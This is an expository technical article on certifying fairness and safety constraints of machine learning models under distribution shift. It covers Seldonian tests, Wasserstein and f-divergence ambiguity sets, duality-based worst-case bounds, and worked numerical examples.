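# Distributionally robust ambiguity sets for certifying fairness and safety constraints under unknown shift

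## Constraints, guarantees and shifted populations

A machine learning model learns from data gathered in one population and then informs decisions about people in another. The second population may live in a different place or at a later time, or it may contain a different mix of people. A requirement on the model's behaviour, such as approving loans at similar rates for men and women, can hold in the first population and fail in the second. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, describe a disease predictor that is fair in one hospital but unfair in another that serves a different community.

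Distributionally robust certification is one way to guarantee that a fairness or safety requirement holds when the population may shift. Practitioners choose a set of possible populations near the training data, called an ambiguity set, and prove that the requirement holds for every population in it. The mathematics comes from distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Its use for fairness and safety is much newer, and researchers disagree about which populations belong in the ambiguity set.

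### Constraints and tolerances

Let θ be a model, and let g(θ) be a measure of its unfair or unsafe behaviour minus the tolerance, which is the amount its users will accept. The constraint is g(θ) ≤ 0. For safety, g can be as simple as the probability of a harmful outcome minus a limit. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives a sample instruction of this form: "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%".

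Suppose a model's decisions harm 2% of the people in group 0 and 10% of those in group 1. Group 1 makes up 20% of the training population, so the overall rate of harm is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If the limit is 8%, then g(θ) = 0.036 − 0.08 = −0.044, so the model satisfies its constraint by 4.4 percentage points.

Fairness constraints compare groups. Write A for a person's group, Y for the true label (1 if the person would in fact repay the loan, say) and Ŷ for the model's prediction. Demographic parity requires similar rates of positive predictions in any two groups a and a′:

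|Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance. Moving ε to the left-hand side gives a constraint of the form g(θ) ≤ 0. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people with Y = 1, so it asks for similar true positive rates. Equalized odds asks for similar true positive rates and similar false positive rates, which makes two constraints. The choice between them is contentious. As Barrainkua and colleagues point out, a model can reach demographic parity by handing out approvals at random in the disadvantaged group, while the definitions that condition on Y presuppose labels free of bias.

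### The Seldonian test

In practice nobody knows g(θ), because it is a property of a whole population and the developers have only a sample. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed placing the requirement on the training algorithm. If a(D) is the model that an algorithm a produces from data D, the algorithm must satisfy

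Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user picks δ, commonly 0.05, and the probability is over the random draw of the data. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that provide this high-confidence guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

Their algorithms split the data into two parts. The algorithm uses the first part to search for a single candidate model that does its main task well and seems likely to pass a test on the second part. For that test, it computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g, a number that lies at or above the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm returns the candidate if the bound is zero or less, and No Solution Found (NSF) otherwise. The split matters because a search over many models favours those that look safe on the data it uses, and some of them look safe by luck. The second part had no influence on the choice,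 so that luck does not bias the test.

Hoeffding's inequality gives one such bound by adding √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the harm rate observed among n people. Suppose the held-out data cover 1,000 people, of whom the candidate harms 36. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.6% + 3.9% = 7.5%, just under the 8% limit, so the algorithm returns the model. With 18 harmed out of 500, the observed rate is the same but the bound rises to 9.1%, so the algorithm returns NSF. Student's t-test often gives tighter bounds, but it relies on approximations that are reasonable but strictly false. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

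Returning NSF counts as satisfying the constraint, so an algorithm that always returned it would meet the guarantee but be useless. Users also need a fallback for when the algorithm returns NSF. In the simulated diabetes treatment in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), the fallback was the patient's initial insulin policy, which stayed in force until the data supported a safe change. δ limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe model across all possible data sets, including those that end in NSF. If every available candidate were unsafe, the test could still pass one of them in 5% of data sets, and every model that users received would then be unsafe.

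The 2019 experiments used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness that included the three above. The Seldonian classifier satisfied each definition at δ = 0.05, while two other fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one. *Conformal Policy Control* has since pointed out that a Seldonian algorithm certifies only the models it returns and cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

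### Why the guarantee stays with the training population

All of this concerns a single population. Let P be the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution, and let g(θ; P) and g(θ; Q) be the constraint's values under each. The held-out data come from P, so the safety test bounds g(θ; P). If Q changes while P stays fixed, the data, the candidate and the test result stay the same, but g(θ; Q) can take almost any value. For example, Q could consist entirely of people the model harms, which would make the harm rate 100%, and no amount of data from P can rule out such a Q.

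Any statement about Q therefore needs an assumption that ties Q to P. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shift is impossible without information beyond the training sample.

Assumptions about shift differ in what they allow to change. In a demographic shift, the proportions of groups change while the distribution within each group stays the same. In a covariate shift, the features change (incomes fall in a recession, for example) while the relation between features and label stays the same. In a label shift, the label becomes more or less common, as when a disease is more prevalent in one region than in another. In a concept shift, the relation between features and label changes. Barrainkua and colleagues add that most real shifts combine several of these,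 which is a difficulty for any method that allows only one kind.

A given shift threatens some constraints more than others. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, work this out for demographic shift. If the model gives positive predictions at rate r₀ in group 0 and r₁ in group 1, and group 1 has share π, the overall rate is r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀), which is linear in π. The demographic parity gap, |r₁ − r₀|, does not depend on π. So a change in the proportions of men and women does not affect a parity constraint between them, although a change in some other proportion, such as the age mix within each sex, can still break it. An overall harm rate, like the overall positive rate, varies linearly with π, so a change in the proportions of men and women can break a constraint on it.

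In the example, suppose the developers know only that group 1 will make up between 10% and 40% of the deployment population. Some methods, but not all, also assume that the rates inside the groups will stay at 2% and 10%.

### Ambiguity sets and robust certificates

An ambiguity set U is the set of deployment distributions over which the constraint must hold. The requirement becomes

sup g(θ; Q) ≤ 0, with the supremum over all Q in U,

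where the supremum is in effect the worst value that g takes in the set. A robust certificate is an upper bound on that worst value. If the certificate is zero or less, the constraint holds for every Q in U. For a Q outside U it proves nothing. Enlarging U can only raise the worst value, so each extra population that the developers guard against makes the constraint harder to certify.

Early ambiguity sets, including Scarf's, contained every distribution with certain moments, such as a given mean and variance. Many researchers moved on because, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. Most sets in current use contain every distribution within a given radius of a centre, usually the empirical distribution P_N, which gives equal weight to each of the N observed points.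 The distance can be a Wasserstein distance, which is the least average cost of moving probability mass to turn one distribution into the other, or an f-divergence, which measures how unevenly one distribution reweights the other.

Ordinary distributionally robust optimization searches for the model with the smallest worst-case loss. Certifying an existing model requires only finding the worst case for that model, but fairness makes even this harder. An expected loss is an average, so it is linear in the distribution Q. A fairness gap is a difference of conditional probabilities, each a ratio of two averages, and the denominators generally change with Q too. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) certifies group fairness over a Wasserstein ball, where a second difficulty arises because yes-or-no predictions make the fairness measures discontinuous, while the usual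 bounds assume smooth losses.

### Two jobs for one radius

Two gaps separate the data from the deployment population. P_N differs from P because the sample is finite, and P differs from Q because the population changed. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) call the first gap overfitting and the second distributional shift, but use a single ball around P_N to address both.

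A single radius can cover both sampling error and shift if the distance obeys the triangle inequality, as the Wasserstein distance does. If P_N lies within a distance s of P with probability at least 1 − δ, and Q lies within a distance c of P, then a ball of radius s + c around P_N contains Q with probability at least 1 − δ. Kullback-Leibler divergence, a popular f-divergence, does not obey the triangle inequality, so s and c cannot simply be added.

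Even where the sampling allowance s and the change allowance c can be added together, only s shrinks as the sample grows. In a random sample of 1,000 people from the example's training population, the observed share of group 1 falls within about 2.5 percentage points of the true 20% in 95% of samples. With 100,000 people, the margin is a quarter of a point. The change expected at deployment, up to 20 points, is the same for either sample. Statistical theory can supply s, but c has to come from another source because the sample contains no draws from Q.

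Much of the literature doesn't state whether a radius allows for sampling error, distribution shift or both. Kuhn and colleagues' review of statistical guarantees treats the radius as a function of the sample size N and considers how fast it should shrink. Li and colleagues observe that most existing generalization bounds need a radius that vanishes as data accumulate, so the method protects against overfitting but not against shifts that persist. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead calibrates the radius from the estimated likelihood that features will shift.

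Other papers do not separate sampling error from shift. Ehyaei and colleagues introduce their radius as a bound on how far the real distribution may drift, then ask how to set it as a function of N. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson, 2026) presents one Wasserstein radius as protection against both. In its tests on power-plant scheduling and staff allocation, the robust model was more conservative when the test distribution matched the training distribution. Under shift, it cut total cost by up to 76.5% compared with a conventional predictive model. These results are useful, but they do not show how much of a given radius covers sampling error and how much covers shift. This matters because if a developer ties the whole radius to N, collecting more data removes the protection against shift.

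### Four positions

Researchers who build sets from Wasserstein distance expect deployment to bring individuals unlike any in the data. Their standing objection to the main alternative, made in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), is that a Kullback-Leibler set around an empirical distribution contains no distribution that gives weight to a point absent from the sample. Defenders of f-divergence sets expect the same kinds of people in different proportions. Blanchet and colleagues describe an adversary who reweights the sample points, subject to a budget.

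A narrower position lets only demographic proportions change. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) takes this position with Shifty, an algorithm that extends the Seldonian test. Taturyan and colleagues argue in favour of such specific structure because it yields informative deployment guarantees, whereas generic ambiguity sets can yield vacuous ones. The remaining position combines a distance bound with structure. For example, Ehyaei and colleagues use a ball that assigns infinite cost to changing a person's group or true label. Because this lets features change but fixes the share of group 1, such a ball would miss the expected shift in the running example at every radius.

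These positions differ on four points. The first is how conservative the certificates are, meaning how far their bounds lie above the worst value that realistic shifts produce. The same model, at 3.6% against a limit of 8%, can pass under one set and fail under another. The second is how to choose the size of a set before seeing Q. The third is what guarantee remains when the developers must work from P_N instead of P. The fourth, an open empirical question, is how often the shifts that deployed models meet fall inside any of these sets.

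## Wasserstein sets: guarding against changed individuals

Suppose a lender trains a model on applicants from one region and then opens branches in another. Most applicants in the new region resemble someone in the training data, but hardly any have exactly the same income, debts and employment history. To certify the model for the new branches, the lender needs an ambiguity set that contains populations like this one. Wasserstein balls contain them because the Wasserstein distance between two populations depends on how far apart their members are. If every applicant's income rises by 1%, this distance is small. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the sample is infinite whether incomes rise by 1% or tenfold, because the new incomes almost never coincide with the old ones.

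The standing objection to f-divergence sets is that they leave out points absent from the sample. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann point out in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) that this matters most when there are many features or few data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn conclude in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) that if the features vary continuously, the training distribution P lies outside every Kullback-Leibler ball around P_N, however large the radius. A Wasserstein ball around the same sample contains both continuous and discrete distributions, and with a suitable radius it contains P with high probability. This is the strongest argument for Wasserstein sets, since it is odd to guard against departures from P with a set that leaves out P. Smoothing the centre of an f-divergence set removes this defect,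 and Chen and colleagues credit Jiang and Guan with doing so.

In return, the developers must define the distance between any two individuals. That distance determines which shifts the set contains, and the rest of the method follows from it.

### Putting a price on movement

Let z = (x, a, y) be one person's features, group and label, and let c(z, z′) be the cost of changing z into z′. A transport plan π is a joint distribution over pairs (z, z′) in which z has distribution P and z′ has distribution Q, so it specifies how much probability moves from each point to each other point. The Wasserstein distance of order q is the cost of the cheapest plan:

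W_q(P, Q) = ( inf over π of E_π[c(z, z′)^q] )^(1/q).

The exponent q ≥ 1 controls how much weight long moves get. A plan that moves a tenth of the population by one unit and leaves everyone else in place counts as a shift of 0.1 when q = 1 and about 0.32 when q = 2. When q = ∞, only the longest move matters, so the same plan counts as a shift of 1.

From here on, δ is the radius, as is usual in the literature on these sets, and no longer a failure probability. A robust certificate needs the largest value of E_Q[ψ(z)] over all Q with W_q(P, Q) ≤ δ, where ψ(z) is one person's contribution to the constraint (e.g. 1 if the model harms them and 0 otherwise). There are infinitely many such Q, but duality reduces the problem to a search over a single number.

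Imagine an adversary who starts from P and picks a transport plan, trying to make E_π[ψ(z′)] as large as possible on a budget of E_π[c(z, z′)^q] ≤ δ^q. Choose any price λ ≥ 0 per unit of transport. Every plan within the budget leaves δ^q − E_π[c(z, z′)^q] unspent, which is zero or more, so adding λ times that amount cannot lower the total:

E_π[ψ(z′)] ≤ λδ^q + E_π[ψ(z′) − λc(z, z′)^q].

No shared budget appears on the right-hand side, so the adversary can treat each person separately and send z to whichever z′ gives the best value net of the price. Replacing the last term by that best value gives an upper bound for every λ. Strong duality theorems, which Ehyaei and colleagues take from several earlier papers, establish that under mild conditions the smallest of these bounds equals the worst case:

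sup E_Q[ψ(z)] = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ^q + E_P[ sup over z′ of ( ψ(z′) − λc(z, z′)^q ) ] },

with the supremum on the left over the ball. The first term, λδ^q, is the value of the whole budget at price λ. The second is the average, over people in P, of the most the adversary can get from each of them after paying for the move. A low price makes the second term large and a high price makes the first term large, and the infimum balances them. Since every λ gives a valid upper bound, a developer who stops the minimization early still has a sound certificate, only a looser one.

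When the centre is P_N, the average runs over N data points, which leaves one minimization over λ and N separate searches for z′. These searches can still be hard. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn report that the best earlier methods relied on global optimization, which required considerable computation and did not guarantee finding the true worst case. They showed that the problem becomes a finite convex program when the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions. When q = ∞, there is no λ to optimize. Each person can move by up to δ, and the worst case is the average of the worst values within δ of each person.

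### Safety as a distance to harm

For a yes-or-no constraint, the search for z′ is simple. Someone whom the model already harms contributes 1 without moving. For anyone else, the adversary either leaves them in place and gets 0, or moves them to the nearest point of the unsafe set and gets 1 − λd^q, where d is their distance from that set. Moving them further would only increase the penalty. The worst case therefore depends on the data only through these N distances.

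Chen and colleagues describe the resulting worst-case distribution for q = 1. The adversary moves people in order of distance, nearest first, until the budget runs out, and the last person may move only in part (a fraction of their probability crosses while the rest stays put). This leads to an exact test for a chance constraint, which is a limit ε on the probability of an unsafe outcome. Sort the distances so that d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_N, with zeros for people who are already unsafe. For any positive radius, the constraint holds over the whole ball exactly when

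(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_εN) / N ≥ δ.

The left-hand side is the minimum transport needed to make a fraction ε of the sample unsafe. If it is at least the radius, the adversary cannot raise the harm rate above ε.

In the Seldonian example, the model harms 36 of 1,000 people, and the limit is 8%. The adversary reaches the limit by moving 44 more people to where the model harms them. If the nearest 44 are an average distance of 0.05 away, the Wasserstein distance is 44 × 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.0022, so the model passes at any radius up to 0.0022 and fails beyond it. A second model with the same observed harm rate could pass at ten times that radius if its nearest 44 people were ten times further away.

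Testing a fixed model only requires computing the distances and sorting them. Searching for a model that satisfies the constraint is much harder because the distances change with every candidate. When the safety conditions are linear, which excludes most neural networks, Chen and colleagues turn the search into a mixed-integer conic program, an optimization problem in which some variables, here one for each of the N data points, can only be 0 or 1. The ball adds N + 1 continuous variables and N constraints to the same problem at radius zero, a modest increase for a problem that is already NP-hard. If distance is measured in the 1-norm or the ∞-norm, the program becomes a mixed-integer linear one, which off-the-shelf software can handle. Xie independently derived similar reformulations in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (2018).

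Many practitioners avoid integer variables by bounding the conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst ε share of outcomes, instead of the probability of harm. For a linear safety condition, this means giving people inside the unsafe set a negative distance equal in size to their depth inside it. Suppose the 36 harmed people lie at an average depth of 0.1. The sum of the 80 smallest distances is then 44 × 0.05 − 36 × 0.1 = −1.4, so the model fails at every radius, although the exact test passes it up to a radius of 0.0022. The substitute never passes a model that the exact test would fail, but Chen and colleagues show that it can lead to severely inferior decisions. The example suggests that this happens because the substitute penalizes the severity of harms, while the original constraint limits only how often they occur.

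### Group fairness with fixed proportions

The duality formula does not apply directly to a fairness gap, because the gap's denominators can change with Q. Ehyaei and colleagues get around this through their choice of cost. They first write the common fairness measures in one form. Let S₀ and S₁ be two disjoint sets of group-and-label combinations with probabilities p₀ and p₁, and let h(x) be 1 if the model accepts a person with features x and 0 if it rejects them. The gap is

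F(P, θ) = E_P[ h(x) · ( 1{(a, y) ∈ S₀}/p₀ − 1{(a, y) ∈ S₁}/p₁ ) ],

which is the acceptance rate in S₀ minus the acceptance rate in S₁. If S₀ and S₁ are the two groups, this is the demographic parity gap. If they contain only the people in each group with Y = 1, it is the equal opportunity gap. Equalized odds needs two such pairs of sets, and the larger gap must stay within the tolerance.

The cost of changing z into z′ is the distance d(x, x′) between the features if the group and label stay the same, and infinite otherwise. Ehyaei and colleagues describe this as absolute trust in the recorded groups and labels. They adopted it from earlier work on training fair classifiers over Wasserstein balls, including Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) on logistic regression and Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021) on support vector machines.

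Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the resulting ball consists of exactly those Q that keep the centre's proportions of each group-and-label combination and satisfy

Σ over (a, y) of P(a, y) · W_q(Q_ay, P_ay)^q ≤ δ^q,

where P_ay and Q_ay are the distributions of features among people with group a and label y. The denominators p₀ and p₁ are now constants. The gap becomes an ordinary expectation, and duality applies.

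The fixed proportions rule out some realistic shifts. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) describes a hospital that trained a model on data from 2019 to satisfy equalized odds. By 2023 the disease had become much more common in one demographic group but not in another. That population lies outside the ball at every radius. Equalized odds compares rates among people with the same group and label, so changing only how many people have each combination does not affect it. If restoring the old proportions would bring the 2023 population back into the ball, the certificate for equalized odds still covers it. Demographic parity, however, can be violated by a change in prevalence alone. Suppose the model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups. At a prevalence of 10%, it flags 17% of each group. If prevalence in one group rises to 30%, it flags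 31% of that group, which opens a gap of 14 percentage points that no radius covers.

With the proportions fixed, the ball still contains some concept shifts as well as covariate shifts, because moving people's features while keeping their labels can change the relation between features and labels.

### Who is close to the boundary

The adversary can widen the gap in favour of S₀ in two ways, by getting rejected members of S₀ accepted or accepted members of S₁ rejected. Moving anyone else is useless or counterproductive. For q = ∞, Ehyaei and colleagues show that the gap grows by

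Pr(rejected and within δ of acceptance | S₀) + Pr(accepted and within δ of rejection | S₁).

A gap can also widen in favour of S₁, so a complete certificate requires repeating the calculation with the two sets swapped and keeping the larger result.

From this formula they derive a simpler sufficient condition. The model passes if

Pr(within δ of the boundary) / min(p₀, p₁) + |F(P, θ)| ≤ ε.

They conclude that a small minority makes robust fairness significantly harder to achieve. If 2% of the population lies within δ of the boundary, the first term is 10 percentage points when the smaller group makes up 20% of the population and 40 points when it makes up 5%. With q = ∞, however, most of this penalty can come from the simplification, which allows everyone near the boundary to belong to the minority. If 2% of each group lies near the boundary, the exact formula adds at most 4 points, regardless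 of the groups' sizes.

For finite q, small groups face a penalty. All moves draw on one budget, and moving a given share of a small group uses less of it because fewer people move. In the duality formula, the adversary moves members of S₀ from as far away as (p₀λ)^(−1/q) and members of S₁ from as far away as (p₁λ)^(−1/q). With q = 1 and groups of 80% and 20%, it moves members of the smaller group from up to four times as far. A developer who switches from q = ∞ to q = 1 therefore also changes how much the certificate depends on group size.

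### Computing the certificate

With N data points and finite q, finding the worst case is a knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. Each useful move is an item. Its value is 1/p₀ for a rejected member of S₀ and 1/p₁ for an accepted member of S₁, with both probabilities estimated from the sample. Its weight is d_i^q, where d_i is the person's distance from the decision boundary, and the bag's capacity is Nδ^q. Because a fraction of a data point's probability mass can move, it is optimal to take the items with the highest value per unit of weight first until the bag is full, splitting the last one if necessary. Dividing the total value by N gives the increase in the gap. Ehyaei and colleagues' algorithm, DRUNE (Distributionally Robust Unfairness Estimator), needs only about N log N steps once it has the distances.

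For example, in a sample of ten people, five in each group, the model accepts three from group 0 and two from group 1, so the demographic parity gap is 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.2. The two rejected members of group 0 are at distances 0.1 and 0.5 from the boundary, and the two accepted members of group 1 are at 0.2 and 0.6. Each group is half the sample, so every item has value 2, and moving any of these four people across the boundary adds 2/10 = 0.2 to the gap. With q = 1, the capacity is 10δ.

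| Radius δ | Capacity | Who crosses | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | nobody | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | the person at 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | the person at 0.1 and half of the person at 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | the people at 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | all four | 1.0 |

The duality formula confirms the fourth row. With multiplier λ = 5, the budget term is 5 × 0.03 = 0.15. The two nearest people contribute 2 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 and 2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1, while the other two are too far away to contribute. The average over ten people is 0.25, and 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.4, which equals the increase from 0.2 to 0.6. The explicit moves show that the gap can reach 0.6, and the dual calculation proves that no distribution in the ball pushes it higher in this direction.

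A radius δ has to be interpreted together with its exponent q. At δ = 0.03 with q = ∞, nobody can cross, because the nearest person is 0.1 away. With q = 2 and δ = 0.01, the capacity is 0.001 and moving the nearest person across uses 0.01, so a tenth of that person crosses and the gap reaches only 0.22. Distances also depend on the units of the features.

Computing the distances is the hard part in practice. For a linear classifier, the distance is exactly the absolute score divided by a norm of the weights. For curved boundaries, DRUNE uses either a Newton method to search for the closest boundary point to each person, or a grid method whose computation grows linearly with the number of grid points, which itself grows exponentially with the number of features. For one common kernel classifier, Ehyaei and colleagues call the exact distance intractable and offer a first-order approximation.

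These approximations can make a certificate too optimistic. Any boundary point the Newton method finds is at least as far away as the nearest one, so converging to the wrong point overstates the distance. The adversary then appears to need larger moves than it does, and the computed worst case is too low. A rigorous certificate for a nonlinear model would need lower bounds on the distances.

### Margins

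The gap grows with the radius at a rate that depends on whether anyone sits right at the boundary. Suppose first that there is an empty margin, so that every person worth moving is at least a distance s from it. Each unit of probability then costs at least s^q to move, and a budget of δ^q buys at most δ^q/s^q. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the increase in the gap is at most

δ^q / min(p₀s₀^q, p₁s₁^q),

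where s₀ and s₁ are the margins for the movable members of S₀ and S₁.

Without a margin, some people are so close to the boundary that the adversary can move them across it at almost no transport cost. If people are spread evenly near the boundary, moving everyone within a distance s of it has a total transport cost proportional to s^(q+1). The adversary's budget is δ^q, so it can clear a strip of width proportional to δ^(q/(q+1)), and the gap grows at that rate. For small radii, this increase is much larger than it would be with a margin. With q = 2, reducing the radius to a tenth cuts the increase to about a hundredth if there is a margin, but only to about a fifth if there is none. Two models with the same accuracy and the same measured gap can therefore have very different certificates, and a developer can improve a certificate by placing the boundary where there are few people.

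That route can also lead to useless models. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that for every tolerance some non-constant classifier satisfies the robust constraint, but the one they construct accepts almost everyone in every population in the ball. It has almost no gap because it treats almost everyone the same. The proof guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is accurate.

### What the experiments tested

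Ehyaei and colleagues ran experiments on eight data sets, including US census records, insurance claims and law school admissions. In one experiment, they drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people and measured the fairness gaps in each, first retraining the model on every sample and then keeping a single model fixed. The gaps varied widely in both versions, particularly on HELOC, a data set of applications for home equity credit lines in which the groups are people above and below the median age. An auditor with only one such sample could therefore reach quite different verdicts on the same model by chance.

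The main test of the certificate also used HELOC. Each of its 10,000 repetitions drew 1,000 people, trained a support vector machine and ran DRUNE with δ = 0.01 and q = 2. The test compared the worst-case gap with the gap in the sample and with a "true" gap. The worst-case gap typically exceeded the true one, in line with the paper's finite-sample theorems. An appendix instead gives the settings as δ = 0.001 and 1,000 repetitions. This difference matters because with q = 2 a tenfold smaller radius means a hundredfold smaller budget. At δ = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the adversary can move ten people who lie 0.1 from the boundary, which adds 2 percentage points to the gap between two groups of equal size. At δ = 0.001 it can move a tenth of one such person.

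With either radius, the "true" gap is the model's gap on the full HELOC data set, from which every sample came. The training and deployment populations are therefore the same, so the experiment tests whether the ball covers sampling error, not whether it protects against shift. Testing that protection would require a population that differs from the training data, such as census records from a later year or another state.

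## f-divergence sets: guarding against reweighted populations

Many shifts change the mix of people in a population without introducing new kinds of people. For example, when a lender starts advertising to students, most of the new applicants resemble people already in its records, but they arrive in different proportions. An f-divergence set covers such changes as long as the adversary's weights are not too uneven.

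The adversary can choose the weights by any rule, including one based on characteristics that nobody recorded. If a model fails for tenants with two jobs and a recent divorce, the set includes populations with more such tenants, even if no auditor defined that group. It also includes populations with different proportions of groups and labels, which Ehyaei and colleagues' Wasserstein ball excludes.

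These certificates also need very little information, because the worst case over such a set depends only on the distribution of losses at its centre, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note. An auditor who knows how many of 1,000 people the model harmed can compute the worst case without seeing their features, the model or its decision boundary, and without defining a distance between individuals.

### Measuring how uneven the weights are

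Let r(z) = Q(z)/P(z) be the weight that turns P into Q. A person with r = 2 is twice as common in Q, and the average weight under P is 1. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence of Q from P is

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(r(z))],

and the ambiguity set contains every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, where ρ is the radius. The choice of f determines how much each weight costs. As an example, suppose first-time borrowers grow from half of all applicants to three quarters, so they get weight 1.5 and everyone else gets 0.5.

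| Divergence | f(t) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | t log t − t + 1 | 0.13 |
| Chi-square | (t − 1)² | 0.25 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | ½(√t − 1)² | 0.034 |
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | 0.25 |

Total variation is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the Hellinger distance for fairness certificates. This distance runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations that do not overlap.

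The formula assumes that everyone in Q has some probability under P. Kuhn and colleagues explain that if f(t) grows faster than t, as it does for KL and chi-square, the divergence is infinite whenever Q puts any weight on a point outside the support of P. Total variation and Hellinger distance stay finite, so their sets can include distributions that put a limited share of their weight on new points, although much of the literature adds a condition that excludes them.

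The ambiguity set that a given radius defines depends on the convention used for the divergence. Some papers halve the chi-square divergence, and swapping P and Q in the KL divergence gives a different set.

### The worst case under KL and chi-square

Let ψ(z) again be one person's contribution to the constraint. The adversary wants to maximize E_Q[ψ] subject to KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. As with transport, putting a price λ > 0 on the budget gives an upper bound for every Q within it:

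E_Q[ψ] ≤ λρ + E_Q[ψ] − λKL(Q‖P).

To find the largest value of the last two terms, let Q_λ be the population that weights each person in proportion to exp(ψ(z)/λ). Substituting these weights into the definition of KL gives

E_Q[ψ] − λKL(Q‖P) = λ log E_P[exp(ψ/λ)] − λKL(Q‖Q_λ).

A divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest when Q = Q_λ and the final term vanishes. Every λ therefore gives a valid upper bound, and the best one equals the worst case:

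sup E_Q[ψ] = inf over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E_P[exp(ψ/λ)] }.

The two sides are equal because the adversary can usually tune λ until Q_λ uses the whole budget. If the budget is too large for that, λ falls towards zero and the bound becomes the largest value of ψ. Hu and Hong proved this formula in 2013. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) restates their theorem with the condition that the exponential average is finite when λ is large enough. Yes-or-no harms always meet this condition. Heavy-tailed losses, such as the cost of rare disasters, may not, and the worst case is then infinite at every positive radius.

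The chi-square bound takes one application of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Since the weights average 1, the change in the mean is

E_Q[ψ] − E_P[ψ] = E_P[(r − 1)(ψ − E_P[ψ])] ≤ √(E_P[(r − 1)²] · Var_P(ψ)).

The first factor under the root is the chi-square divergence, which is at most ρ, so

sup E_Q[ψ] ≤ E_P[ψ] + √(ρ · Var_P(ψ)).

To reach this bound, the adversary must raise the weights of people whose ψ is above the mean and lower the weights of those below it, moving each weight away from 1 in proportion to the person's distance from the mean. The bound is exact if this rule gives nobody a negative weight, that is, if nobody's ψ lies more than 1/√ρ standard deviations below the mean. Duchi and Namkoong derive this condition for sets around P_N in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016). When the condition fails, the bound is still valid, and they show that it exceeds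 the true worst case by at most ρ times the range of ψ.

### Yes-or-no harms reduce to two numbers

Suppose the model harms a share p of the training population, and the adversary wants to raise that share to q. The cheapest way is to give every harmed person the same weight, q/p, and everyone else the weight (1 − q)/(1 − p). Because f is convex, varying the weights among the harmed people, or among the others, could only add to the cost. The worst case is therefore the largest q for which

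p · f(q/p) + (1 − p) · f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

For KL, the left-hand side is the divergence between two biased coins:

KL(Bernoulli(q) ‖ Bernoulli(p)) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For a harm rate of 1% and a radius of 0.05, the worst-case harm rate is just above 5.5%, because at q = 5.5% the two terms are 0.0938 and −0.0440, which add up to 0.0498. The adversary counts each harmed person about five and a half times and everyone else about 0.95 times. The dual formula gives the same result. With λ = 0.57, the budget term is 2.85% and the logarithmic term is 2.66%, which add up to 5.5%.

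In the running example, where the model harms 3.6% of people and the limit is 8%, the model passes up to a KL radius of 0.021. At a radius of 0.05, its worst-case harm rate is almost 11%.

### A robust limit is a stricter ordinary limit

The worst-case q rises with p, so for a given radius and limit ε, we can find the harm rate ε′ whose worst case is exactly ε. The harm rate stays within ε over the whole set if and only if it is at most ε′ in the training population. At a KL radius of 0.05, guaranteeing a harm rate of at most 5.5% across the set is the same as requiring at most 1% in the training population. Kuhn and colleagues credit the general result, for any f-divergence, to Hu, Hong and So (2013) and Jiang and Guan (2016). *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) uses the term "perturbed risk level" for the stricter limit ε′.

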